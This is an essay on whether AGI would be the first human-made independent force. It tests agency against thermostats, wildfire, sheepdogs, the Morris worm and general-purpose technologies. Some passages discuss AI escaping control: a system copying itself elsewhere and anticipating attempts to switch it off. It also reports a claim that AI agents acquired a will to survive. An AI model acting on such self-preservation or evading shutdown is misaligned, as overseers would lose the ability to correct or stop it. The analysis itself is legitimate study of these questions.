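# Historical precedents for AGI as a new independent force in civilisation

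## What an independent force is, and how to test for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Much of the argument about how such a system would affect the world depends on whether anything people made has ever become an actor in history in its own right, one that others had to reckon with as they would with a king or an invading army. If nothing has, the question is whether AGI would be the first. Some writers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argue that earlier inventions left the decisions to people and that AI does not. Others say history offers plenty of comparisons, such as electricity, nuclear weapons, markets, states, corporations, conquering armies and a rival species.

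People on both sides tend to leave "actor" and "force" undefined, which causes much of their disagreement. "AGI" also needs a careful definition.

### AGI, tools and agents

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Later definitions mostly differ over the human standard a system must meet. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects such definitions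 and criticises them, arguing that human cognition is not general either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels that run from several task domains to the majority of them to the entire suite, and "nearly all" falls between the top two.

None of these definitions requires a system to act on its own, and Gubrud's describes something for people to use. In a comment for *Nature* in early 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego explicitly separated intelligence from autonomy. They argued that the language models of the day already had general intelligence, since we credit individual people with it on weaker evidence. But they also held, as Erika Johnson reported for the university, that growing autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* lists a lack of agency among the objections they answered. One can reject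 their conclusion about AGI and still distinguish what a system can do from whether it acts unprompted.

A tool is something whose holders choose its uses. An agent is something that chooses its own actions to pursue an aim, whether or not it is conscious. A sheepdog is both, because it chooses its own path round the flock while the shepherd decides what it is used for.

Some would reject the phrase "whether or not it is conscious". *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a standard view that agency requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause intentional action. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rely on that view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* when they doubt that AI agents have agency. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living bodies, set stricter conditions. They hold that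 an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have standards of success that come from its own need to survive, and actively regulate its exchanges with the world. No current language model meets those conditions.

The rival, functional view judges agency by what a system does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that a robot may cross a room and carry out complex work there without holding beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise defines a "functional agency" and makes no claim about experience. The functional view is more useful for a comparison across history, because countries have always gone to war with one another without first settling whether a country has mental states.

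A precedent is a past case close enough, in the features that matter, to support a conclusion about a new one, whereas an analogy may only illustrate the new case. Writers and regulators easily confuse the two. In *The Digital Gorilla*, a paper on AI governance, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call this the "analogy trap", in which officials classify AI as software, infrastructure, a platform or a general-purpose technology, and each label brings its own body of rules. They compare this with cryptocurrency, which American authorities treat as property for tax purposes, as a commodity under one regulator, and as a security when it meets the legal test for an investment contract. Each label captures some features of cryptocurrency and hides others. *The Digital Gorilla* grants that institutions normally learn by reasoning from old cases, often successfully. The problem is the order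 of work, and it is safer to list the features that matter before looking for resemblances.

### Five tests

The five tests below are that list. They are working tests for this comparison, drawn partly from the literature on agency. No field uses them as a standard, and a different list would change some of the verdicts.

The first test is whether the thing makes decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. That would include a motion-sensitive light switch, which Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, remark we do not think of as having much agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes something closer to the ordinary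 meaning of deciding, which involves modelling the world, comparing the consequences of alternative actions, and selecting the one that best serves one's goals. An outside observer can test for this by checking whether the thing's choice changes when the consequences of its options change and it can find that out. *Discovering Agents* (2022) bases its definition of agency on that idea.

The answer can be mixed, as it is for the "policy network" in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network maps board positions straight to moves, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) notes that it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. By the reasoning of *Discovering Agents*, however, such a network is generally not an agent once training is over,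 because it is frozen and would not adapt if its moves began to have different effects. It picks a different move when the stones are rearranged, but it would play as before if the rules of Go changed. Deciding therefore comes in degrees, and the range of changes a thing can respond to is a fair measure of the degree.

The next test is whether a thing has aims of its own, meaning that it can form or revise its final goals and not only choose the means to goals that someone else has fixed. Two definitions of an agent from the 1990s, both in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list, differ on this point. Franklin and Graesser's agent pursues "its own agenda", while Wooldridge's acts to meet "design objectives". Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, such as the destination of a driverless car, and leave the system free only to choose sub-goals and plans. Natural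 agents also form and change their final goals. Requiring that an aim have no outside source would be too strict, since people get hunger from evolution and many get their religion from their parents.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a problem for any such test, which is that one can describe every system with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have that goal. A common remedy, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to credit a thing with goals only where doing so helps to explain it. The paper argues that whether this helps also depends on a standpoint that somebody has picked. This seems right about absolute verdicts. It is less of a problem for comparisons that use the same standpoint for every case, and the broken thermostat fails the test anyway because it cannot revise its goals.

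The third property, running without people, means needing neither direction nor upkeep from them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade direction on a six-level scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its principal dictates, and at the highest it performs every task without oversight. Mitchell and colleagues grade direction by what people still control. In their simplest systems a human controls everything. At successive levels the software determines when a function runs, then how, then which functions run at all, and at the highest level it writes and executes new code. Something that needs upkeep but no direction, such as a driverless taxi that people have to charge and fit with new tyres, passes in part. Upkeep doesn't matter over an afternoon, but over a century it matters at least as much as direction.

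A fourth test is whether the thing grows or copies itself by its own activity. There are billions of phones, but they fail this test because factories made them. None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions of agency (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) covers this, nor do Chai and Railton's seven capacities of an agent. The historical reason for including it is that something that spreads by itself can become established before anyone has decided to allow it.

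The last test is the adjustment test, which checks whether the thing forces others to adjust to it. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, something functions as an actor in society when other actors must orient their behaviour around its operations, they treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response, and they "cannot easily bypass or override its influence". Their examples are a bank freezing an account after a fraud-detection system flags it, and millions of drivers changing their route to follow a navigation program's instructions.

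Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this a functional claim rather than an ontological one. It concerns the role a thing plays among others, and leaves open whether the thing is conscious, has intentions or deserves moral standing. They point to corporations, which the law treats as persons without supposing that they are conscious. A functional claim is more practical to test because we can observe whether people rearrange their affairs around a system, but we can't observe beliefs.

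However, the criterion is vague about who the "others" are. The customer with the frozen account cannot override the fraud system, but the bank that installed it can, if only by removing it. The paper replies, in effect, that organisations rebuild their procedures around such systems until removal becomes highly disruptive. That is plausible in some cases, but a system is a weaker example of an independent force if its owner could still remove it, even with serious disruption, than if nobody could. Any judgement that others must adjust to a system should therefore specify which people have no choice.

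To count as an actor rather than a hazard, an entity must produce outputs that others treat as decisions. The adjustment test leaves out this requirement, partly because the decision test already covers it and partly because a hazard can matter to history as much as an actor does. The authors also look for a discrete entity with identifiable outputs, so they do not count markets as actors.

### A thermostat, a wildfire, a working dog and a worm

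Writers on agency often return to the thermostat because it is about the simplest artefact that anyone could describe as wanting something. A forerunner is the water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built around 250 BCE, which had a regulator that kept the flow constant. Mitchell and colleagues note that people had believed only living things could modify their own behaviour in this way. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively. He allowed the thermostat three beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot or all right. *Agents and Devices* explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so describing it as having an aim is neither better nor worse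 than describing it as following a rule.

The thermostat fails the decision test. *Discovering Agents* imagines changing the heater so that switching it on has a different effect. An installed thermostat would keep working as before, but its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the change. The paper therefore finds an agent only in the thermostat combined with the process that created it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a checklist and reaches a similar conclusion. The thermostat senses the effect of its own switching, but it never appraises whether the temperature matters and never revises how it works. The household chooses the setting and can turn the device off. The thermostat earns only a partial pass, for running undirected.

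A wildfire has no more of a mind than a thermostat and decides nothing, but it has a much greater effect. It needs neither direction nor upkeep, it spreads by heating whatever is next to it, and in a strong wind firefighters may be able to do little except move people out of the way. Chai and Railton compare a robot vacuum cleaner, which learns a map of the room and turns itself on as dust builds up, with a speck of dust drifting around the same room. Their paths might look alike, but only the vacuum's is best explained as the pursuit of a task. *Agents and Devices* similarly argues that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, because we would still need physics to explain the curve of its fall. Wind, slope and fuel likewise explain the path of a fire. A fire also would not be an actor under the full criterion in *The Digital Gorilla*, because nobody treats its arrival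 as a decision.

A sheepdog is the opposite in nearly every respect. It watches the flock, sees a ewe about to break away and picks a line to head her off; if she turns, it picks another. It has ends that no shepherd gave it, such as food and play, and sometimes drops the work for them. Some philosophers would count it against the dog that it eats when hungry without ever reflecting on its eating, but the aims test covers having and changing ends, not examining them. Dogs breed without help, though breeders choose the pairs in working lines, and many could fend for themselves if they had to. But a working dog works to command, and the shepherd can call it off with a whistle, shut it in or sell it. The shepherd does not have to adjust to the dog as the sheep do, and sheepdogs have never threatened human control. Thousands of years of breeding have also made dogs partly a human product, so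 the sheepdog is the closest of the four cases to a made thing with a mind of its own.

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor the security of computer networks was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, the program could enter a machine through flaws in the software for mail and for looking up users, through a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, or by guessing passwords. Before installing itself, it checked whether the machine already had a copy. If the machine answered "yes", the worm was supposed to stay out, since several copies would slow the machine and make the worm easier to detect. But Morris feared that programmers would protect their computers by making them answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm copy itself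 anyway at every seventh "yes".

Morris's mistake was letting the worm copy itself one time in seven onto machines that reported already having a copy. At that ratio, a machine that reported this seventy times would end up with ten surplus copies, each searching for more machines to infect. Morris had expected shutdowns, which killed the worm and typically came every week or two, to limit the number of copies. But he had badly underestimated how often a machine would be asked whether it already had one.

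Morris released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide its origin. Donn Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes administrators who arrived at work to find dozens or hundreds of unexplained processes running, and new ones appearing faster than they could kill the old. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but it got through too late because the worm had clogged the route. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

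The worm's scale is uncertain. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the press's figure of 6,000 infected computers came from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which someone then extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who polled users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the 60,000-odd computers then on the Internet. Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also kept them from receiving news of the repairs. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

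By these tests, the worm made no real decisions, because it followed fixed rules even when they exposed it. It had no aims of its own either. Its runaway copying came from a bad estimate by its author, Morris, whose purpose was the only one involved. The worm did run undirected, even after Morris wanted it stopped, though only on machines that other people kept switched on. It also copied itself, and GAO identified it as the first such program to spread over a network automatically, without any user action. For two days, it forced its author and the operators of America's main research computers to adjust to it.

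| Case | Decides | Own aims | Runs without people | Grows or copies itself | Forces people to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Wildfire | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working dog | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Morris worm | No | No | In part | Yes | Yes, for two days |

Something can pass one test and fail another because the properties have different causes. Deciding requires some grasp of consequences, while spreading requires only a process that produces more of itself. Power over others depends at least as much on the surroundings as on the thing itself. By one estimate in the GAO report, about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet in 1988 ran some version of the same operating system, Unix, and without that uniformity the worm would have been a minor problem in a few laboratories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include the surroundings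 in their measure of efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. On their scale of 0 to 5, an agent with limited powers in the physical world scores 3, and so does an agent with considerably greater powers that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. Designers can also separate the properties deliberately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable system stop and consult its user at regular intervals, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

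### The weak sense and the strong sense

"Independent force" can therefore be meant in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it is something that others must adjust to and cannot easily override, so it only has to pass the adjustment test. In the strong sense, it must pass all five tests. The wildfire is an independent force in the weak sense, and the worm briefly was too, but none of the four cases is one in the strong sense.

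Two people might disagree about whether AGI would be the first independent force humans have made. One says it would not, because a student's worm infected thousands of computers in 1988 and its author could not stop it. The other says it would, because the worm had no aims and could not have changed them if it had. They may agree on every fact about the worm and every forecast about AGI, and disagree only because one uses the weak sense of "independent force" and the other uses the strong sense.

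The same thing happens with claims about the present. When Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that certain AI systems already function as actors, their evidence is about dependence, meaning who has to respond to the outputs and how hard the systems are to remove. They never claimed that a fraud detector has aims of its own, so pointing out that it has none doesn't refute them. Nor does their evidence show that a strong independent force has arrived. Mitchell and colleagues treat agency and control as separate questions. They doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, but they argue against building fully autonomous ones because people would lose control of them. The worm shows that these two positions are consistent.

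AGI could either be or not be an independent force, in both the weak and the strong sense. A system that matched people at every kind of mental work, but only answered questions for owners who were free to ignore its answers, would not be one even in the weak sense. It is harder to say whether an AGI would stay like that. If autonomy is a design decision, its makers can decline to grant it, but this assumes that makers get what they design, and Morris did not. Once two people agree on which sense they mean, their remaining disagreement is about a matter of fact, namely whether general ability tends to bring goals of its own and the means of keeping itself running, or whether someone would have to build those in.

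## The argument that AGI would have no precedent

Predictions that machines would become an independent force are older than computers and have changed a good deal over 160 years. Writers who call AGI "the first" often differ on what it would be the first of.

### The claim since 1863

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* asks what will succeed people as the dominant creature on Earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler wrote that people were giving machines more power every day, along with a self-regulating ability that would one day serve machines as intellect serves us. In the end people would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines how much people would like to see a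 fertile union between two steam engines), but it makes the serious point that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them.

He thought machines had a precedent, because plants had developed out of the mineral world and animals had followed plants. A "mechanical kingdom" was next. That makes the letter a forerunner of the second-species argument, which compares AGIs to a more capable species.

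Alan Turing gave two talks about thinking machines on British radio in 1951. One was *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a discussion programme made in Manchester, and Wilks (2019) quotes the other in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that we should feel greatly humbled even so. He therefore treated intelligence and control as separate matters, since people might still be able to turn off a machine more intelligent than they are.

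The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, which would bring an explosive development in science. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that such machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. His best-known passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would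 therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Given that condition, the passage describes something closer to an extraordinarily good tool than to a successor.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, dropped the condition. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also wrote that the past would stop being a guide, since the "singularity" of his title is a point at which "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yet he too relied on a comparison. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he admitted that he had only analogies to offer, and he chose the rise of humankind.

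Yuval Noah Harari is probably the best-known advocate of the claim today. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" at a London festival in September 2023. He said that a human, by contrast, decided to bomb Hiroshima. By the following year he no longer called AI a tool. In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, whereas AI starts to decide which books to print, which cities to bomb and eventually which new AIs to develop. His short essay for a bookseller, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

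At Davos in January 2026, Harari illustrated this argument by comparing AI to a knife. The person holding an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it, but he called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" and said it can also invent new kinds of knives (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, transcript published by Digital Watch, 2026). He also said that AI agents had shown they could acquire a will to survive, but did not specify his evidence. The comparison fits the decision test well but the rest less well, because a knife that could decide would still need someone to sharpen it, and its owner could still lock it in a drawer.

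Harari calls AI "completely new", but he also cites precedents. At Davos he told the story, part myth and part history by his own account, of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. In the 2024 interview Harari warned dictators that powerful subordinates had assassinated, overthrown or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. These comparisons fit his claim if AI is new because it is a manufactured agent. That reading is more modest and more useful than the claim that nothing like AI has ever happened. It implies that our experience with tools is a poor guide to AI, but that our experience with hired soldiers and ambitious courtiers may be a good one.

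Statements by laboratory heads and governments in 2026 are less precise. Demis Hassabis said at Davos, in a conversation released as a World Economic Forum podcast, that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he has also placed the world in the "foothills of the singularity", and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Altman seems to have meant that very fast change has begun. He can hardly have meant Vinge's point at which all models fail, since he still makes forecasts.

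The British government was more specific in a press release of 30 November from the Prime Minister's Office. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported Andy Burnham's view that AI development could soon involve few people or none. That would be a tipping point, at which AI improves itself in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Good described the same mechanism about sixty years earlier. Burnham's proposed remedy is an international agreement, which has many precedents.

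### Four versions

These statements contain four claims, any of which could be true without the others. AGI might be the first human creation to make decisions, the first to invent things, the first to be more intelligent than its makers, or the first that could replace human labour altogether.

Harari makes the claim about deciding in his Hiroshima example. It holds only if no earlier artefact has made a decision and an AI's outputs are its own decisions, not just the working-out of someone else's. But a chess program that searches through the replies to each possible move, and picks a different move when the replies change, already decides in a small way, and such programs are decades old. If deciding is what matters, one of them has a better claim than AGI to be first, and people kept control of the world anyway. The subject of the decisions has since changed. Harari mentions loans, jobs,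 university places and military targets. In each case an institution hands a decision to a machine and could, with some difficulty, take it back. The claim about deciding matters only for decisions that people could not take back.

AGI would be the first made thing that invents only if the new ideas came from the machine, and not from the people who set it problems and choose among its answers. Making other machines would not be enough, since Butler observed in 1863 that machinery was already making machinery, "often after its own kind", while people still did the designing. Invention also does not bring power by itself. A machine that designed a better engine and gave the drawings to engineers who could reject them would be a remarkable adviser, but the engineers would still decide whether to build the engine. Good's case is more worrying because the machine invents its own successor, and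 after a few rounds the engineers may be unable to judge the drawings.

The claim that an AGI would be more intelligent than its makers depends on how intelligence is measured and whom the AGI is compared with. Good compared his machine with any single person, but not with everyone working together, and a large laboratory already outdoes its cleverest member. By the usual definition, an AGI might only equal its makers. Vinge addressed this by saying that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a better one shortly afterwards. That is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence also start with people, either linking them closely to computers or improving their brains biologically, so the result would not be independent of people.

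The labour version of the argument requires machines to replace physical as well as mental work. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI would allow digital systems to replace people wholesale, but replacing all labour would also take machines that can mine copper, lay cable and lift patients for less than it costs to employ people. That would remove the safeguard on which Butler relied, as well as one that has limited every human ruler, the need for other people's cooperation. Harari points out that the most brilliant physicist in the world cannot build an atom bomb alone, because she needs miners, engineers, builders and farmers, and someone has to persuade them all to take part. A system that did not need these people would not have to persuade them. However, if machines did all the world's work but fully obeyed their owners, the result would be a few extremely powerful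 people, which Aguirre lists as a separate danger, rather than a new actor in history.

### The strongest form

A better argument draws on several of these versions and also accounts for the rival candidates:

1. Earlier technologies left decisions to people.
2. Earlier artificial agents, such as states and corporations, acted only through the people who staffed them.
3. Earlier rivals that took control were human or had evolved. Nobody built them.
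4. AGI would make decisions and could run without people.

Therefore AGI would be the first built independent force in the strong sense.

Harari's Davos speech comes close to this. Besides the knife, he discussed legal persons, which are entities with legal rights such as owning property and suing. Many countries recognise corporations as legal persons, New Zealand recognises rivers, and India recognises certain gods. But Harari said that humans make the decisions for these entities. Trustees decide whether a god sues someone, and executives and shareholders decide whether one corporation buys another. AIs could soon run a company without executives, shareholders or trustees.

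The argument as it stands does not support its conclusion. An independent force in the strong sense has to pass all five tests, and the premise about AGI covers only two. A system might make decisions and keep itself running, yet pursue only the goals its owners set, make no copies of itself and shut down on request. Defenders of the argument need to add that AGI would also have aims of its own, spread by its own activity and be hard for people to override. They rarely spell out these additions, which are the hardest parts to establish.

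The premises about the past also have to cover everything people have ever made. Markets are not technologies in the ordinary sense, and many people would not call them agents, but they act only through people, so the second premise can easily be widened to include them. The Morris worm kept running after its author wanted it stopped, so it did not leave its decisions to people, but it made no real decisions either. The first premise would be easier to defend as the claim that earlier technologies made no decisions, or only ones that people could reverse.

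Feral pigs are a harder case for the argument. People bred their ancestors for thousands of years, but once wild, the pigs choose where to feed, raise young without help and force farmers to fence their fields. If the working dog counts as making decisions and having aims, feral pigs arguably pass all five tests. But breeders started with an animal that already made decisions, wanted things and reproduced. The argument therefore holds only if "built" means that people produced those abilities, not merely that they altered a creature that had them.

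A system short of AGI might become an independent force first. The worm spread across a continent without understanding anything, and a program that could also change its tactics and maintain itself might pass all five tests while being useless at law or medicine.

With these repairs the argument is valid. Its premises are that nothing built so far has passed all five tests, that AGI would pass them, and that nothing else built would pass them sooner. Whether these premises are true is still open, and checking them requires quite different kinds of evidence.

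For technologies, the evidence has to show that the people formally in charge could have chosen otherwise. Identifying who gave the order, as we can for the bombing of Hiroshima, is not enough, because an invention can leave those people with few real options. The histories of steam, electricity and nuclear weapons are relevant here. For states and corporations, the question is whether the staff can stop the organisation, or whether it would carry on much the same if all of them resigned and were replaced.

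The premise that no past rival was built is almost certainly true, though a single counterexample would refute it. People disagree about whether it matters. It made no difference to Vortigern that his mercenaries were born rather than manufactured. Anyone who expects AGI to behave like a conquering army or a stronger species is assuming that its origin doesn't matter, while those who expect it to stay under control often rely on its builders being able to choose what they build.

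The premise about AGI is a forecast, so history cannot prove it, although tests of the AI systems of 2026 can provide evidence for or against it. "Without people" is also ambiguous, because it could mean without human direction or without human labour. Burnham's warning concerns direction, since it describes AI research that hardly involves humans. People would still have to make the chips and keep the power on, a difficulty Butler saw in 1863.

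### Is everything unprecedented?

Anything is unprecedented if described in enough detail. The railway was the first machine to carry a crowd across a country faster than a horse could gallop, and the atom bomb was the first device that could destroy a city in a moment, but neither became an independent force. A long list of things that only AGI would do is therefore not evidence of whether people would remain in charge.

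Conversely, a coarse enough description gives everything a precedent. If AGI is described only as "an invention that alarmed people", the historical record is reassuring. Taylor reports that Harari conceded that steam engines and aeroplanes provoked similar warnings and that "in the end it was okay". Harari added that "in the end" is not good enough, since societies took a century or more of disastrous experiments to adapt to industry. This is a fair point about the harm done while societies adapt, but it doesn't establish which description of AGI is right.

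The best answer to both moves is to count only features that affect human control. A feature counts if changing it would alter who can overrule whom. Harari often describes AI as an alien intelligence that is not even organic, but what a system is made of does not matter by this test. If a biologist grew an equally capable system from living cells, people would have the same trouble controlling it. A system's ability to copy itself to a computer in another country does matter, because it affects whether switching off the original would stop the system.

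Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired Harari's Davos session, raised an objection that this check helps to answer. In the Digital Watch transcript, she noted that technology has beaten people before. Cars outrun us and aeroplanes fly, yet we still admire a human sprinter. Harari answered that people define themselves by thinking and never did so by running. That may be right about human pride, which was also Turing's concern, but it doesn't address control. He had given a better answer earlier, to a different question. He argued that people took over the world without being the strongest animals in it because language let them get thousands of strangers to cooperate. We kept control of everything that could outrun us by thinking and persuading, so a machine that did both better would matter in a way that a faster car does not.

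Someone still has to choose the features, and a writer who has already settled on a conclusion can choose ones that support it. To guard against this, the writer should fix the list first and apply it to awkward cases, such as feral pigs, as well as convenient ones.

Even with a fixed list, a sceptic can point out that every item on it has a precedent, since a working dog passes some of the five tests and a wildfire passes the rest. Defenders of the argument reply that nothing people made before combined all five. Aguirre makes a similar reply with a different list. He defines AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says that existing systems may be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Because humans have all three, he thinks a machine with all three could replace them.

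A new combination of features is important when the features change one another's effects. The first telephone with a camera was a new combination, but it was not a turning point in the history of power. Turing's switch works on even a clever machine if it stays in one place, but it is much less useful against one that has copied itself elsewhere and can anticipate when someone will try to turn it off. University experts beat the Morris worm quickly, partly because it followed fixed rules and could not respond to what they did. We can therefore learn a good deal from its defeat about copying without judgement, but rather little about an opponent that could read the repair instructions as they went out.

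## Steam, electricity and nuclear weapons

The argument that AGI would be unprecedented starts from the claim that earlier technologies left decisions to people. Steam engines, dynamos and atom bombs seem to support this, since none of them makes decisions. It is harder to say who could refuse these technologies, and for how long, because people are often left with no alternative to a machine that others chose.

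### General-purpose technologies

Steam power and electricity are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. In the International Monetary Fund article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) contrasts them with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) prefer Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw's definition of a general purpose technology as one that has wide scope for improvement, applies across a broad range of uses, fits into many products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. The last of these probably matters most for growth, because each improvement makes research in other fields more worthwhile. Cheap electric motors, for instance, gave engineers a reason to redesign factories. The resulting list runs from the waterwheel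 to the laser and includes ways of organising work, such as mass production. David and Wright worry that it is too long, since there may not have been so many separate revolutions.

None of the four criteria concerns who makes the decisions. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology, but even if he is right, AI might not be an independent force, because a technology could transform every industry while doing exactly what its owners wanted.

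James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy summarises, found that steam made Britain richer only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and making full use of steam meant moving workers into factories.

Some workers did badly out of mechanisation. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers and pushed up their wages. Power looms later mechanised weaving too. In mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. The historian Robert Allen's figures show that output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated.

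Steam-driven machinery passes the adjustment test for the weavers, who could neither ignore it nor override it. Other people had more choice. Parliament restricted children's hours in textile mills in 1833, and a mill owner could keep his old equipment for as long as he could bear to be undersold. The looms made no decisions, so the weavers lost control of their working lives to mill owners and to the competition among those owners.

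### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison demonstrated his electric lamp in 1879 and opened his first central power stations a few years later. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter's tribute to the economist Paul David, cites his figures for the turn of the century, when only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories. According to David and Wright, electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

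The economic benefit came later still. Economists measure it by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. In American manufacturing, this grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. The total rise in that last decade was about 76 per cent, compared with less than 35 per cent over the previous three combined.

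Much of the delay came from the design of existing factories. In an older mill, a waterwheel or steam engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used them to turn the same shafts. Under this system, called "group drive", each motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of related machines. The building and the order of work stayed the same, so the owner gained little.

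The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Walls no longer needed bracing to support overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and with less backtracking. Electricians could also rewire one department while the others kept running. Fifteen of seventeen major industry groups needed less capital per unit of output during the 1920s, which reversed the long-term trend.

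To get these gains, an owner usually had to abandon a factory that still worked, which was unprofitable for a long time. Electricity was also fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' real rates fell substantially. They fell partly because of larger power stations and longer transmission lines, and partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could attract more investment. Construction of new factories then had to wait for the investment boom of the 1920s.

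David and Wright attribute the faster productivity growth to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The war and then new laws cut off this flow. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests common causes rather than a series of separate inventions.

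The delay is also evidence that people could override the technology. For two decades after 1900, many factory owners weighed the costs of electric power and kept their drive shafts. Adoption depended on old buildings losing their value, utilities cutting their rates and investors gaining confidence. By the late 1920s refusing was harder, because a manufacturer who kept his shafts had to compete with rivals who had removed theirs. But people still decided whether to build each new power station and factory, and they could have decided differently.

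### AI as a normal technology

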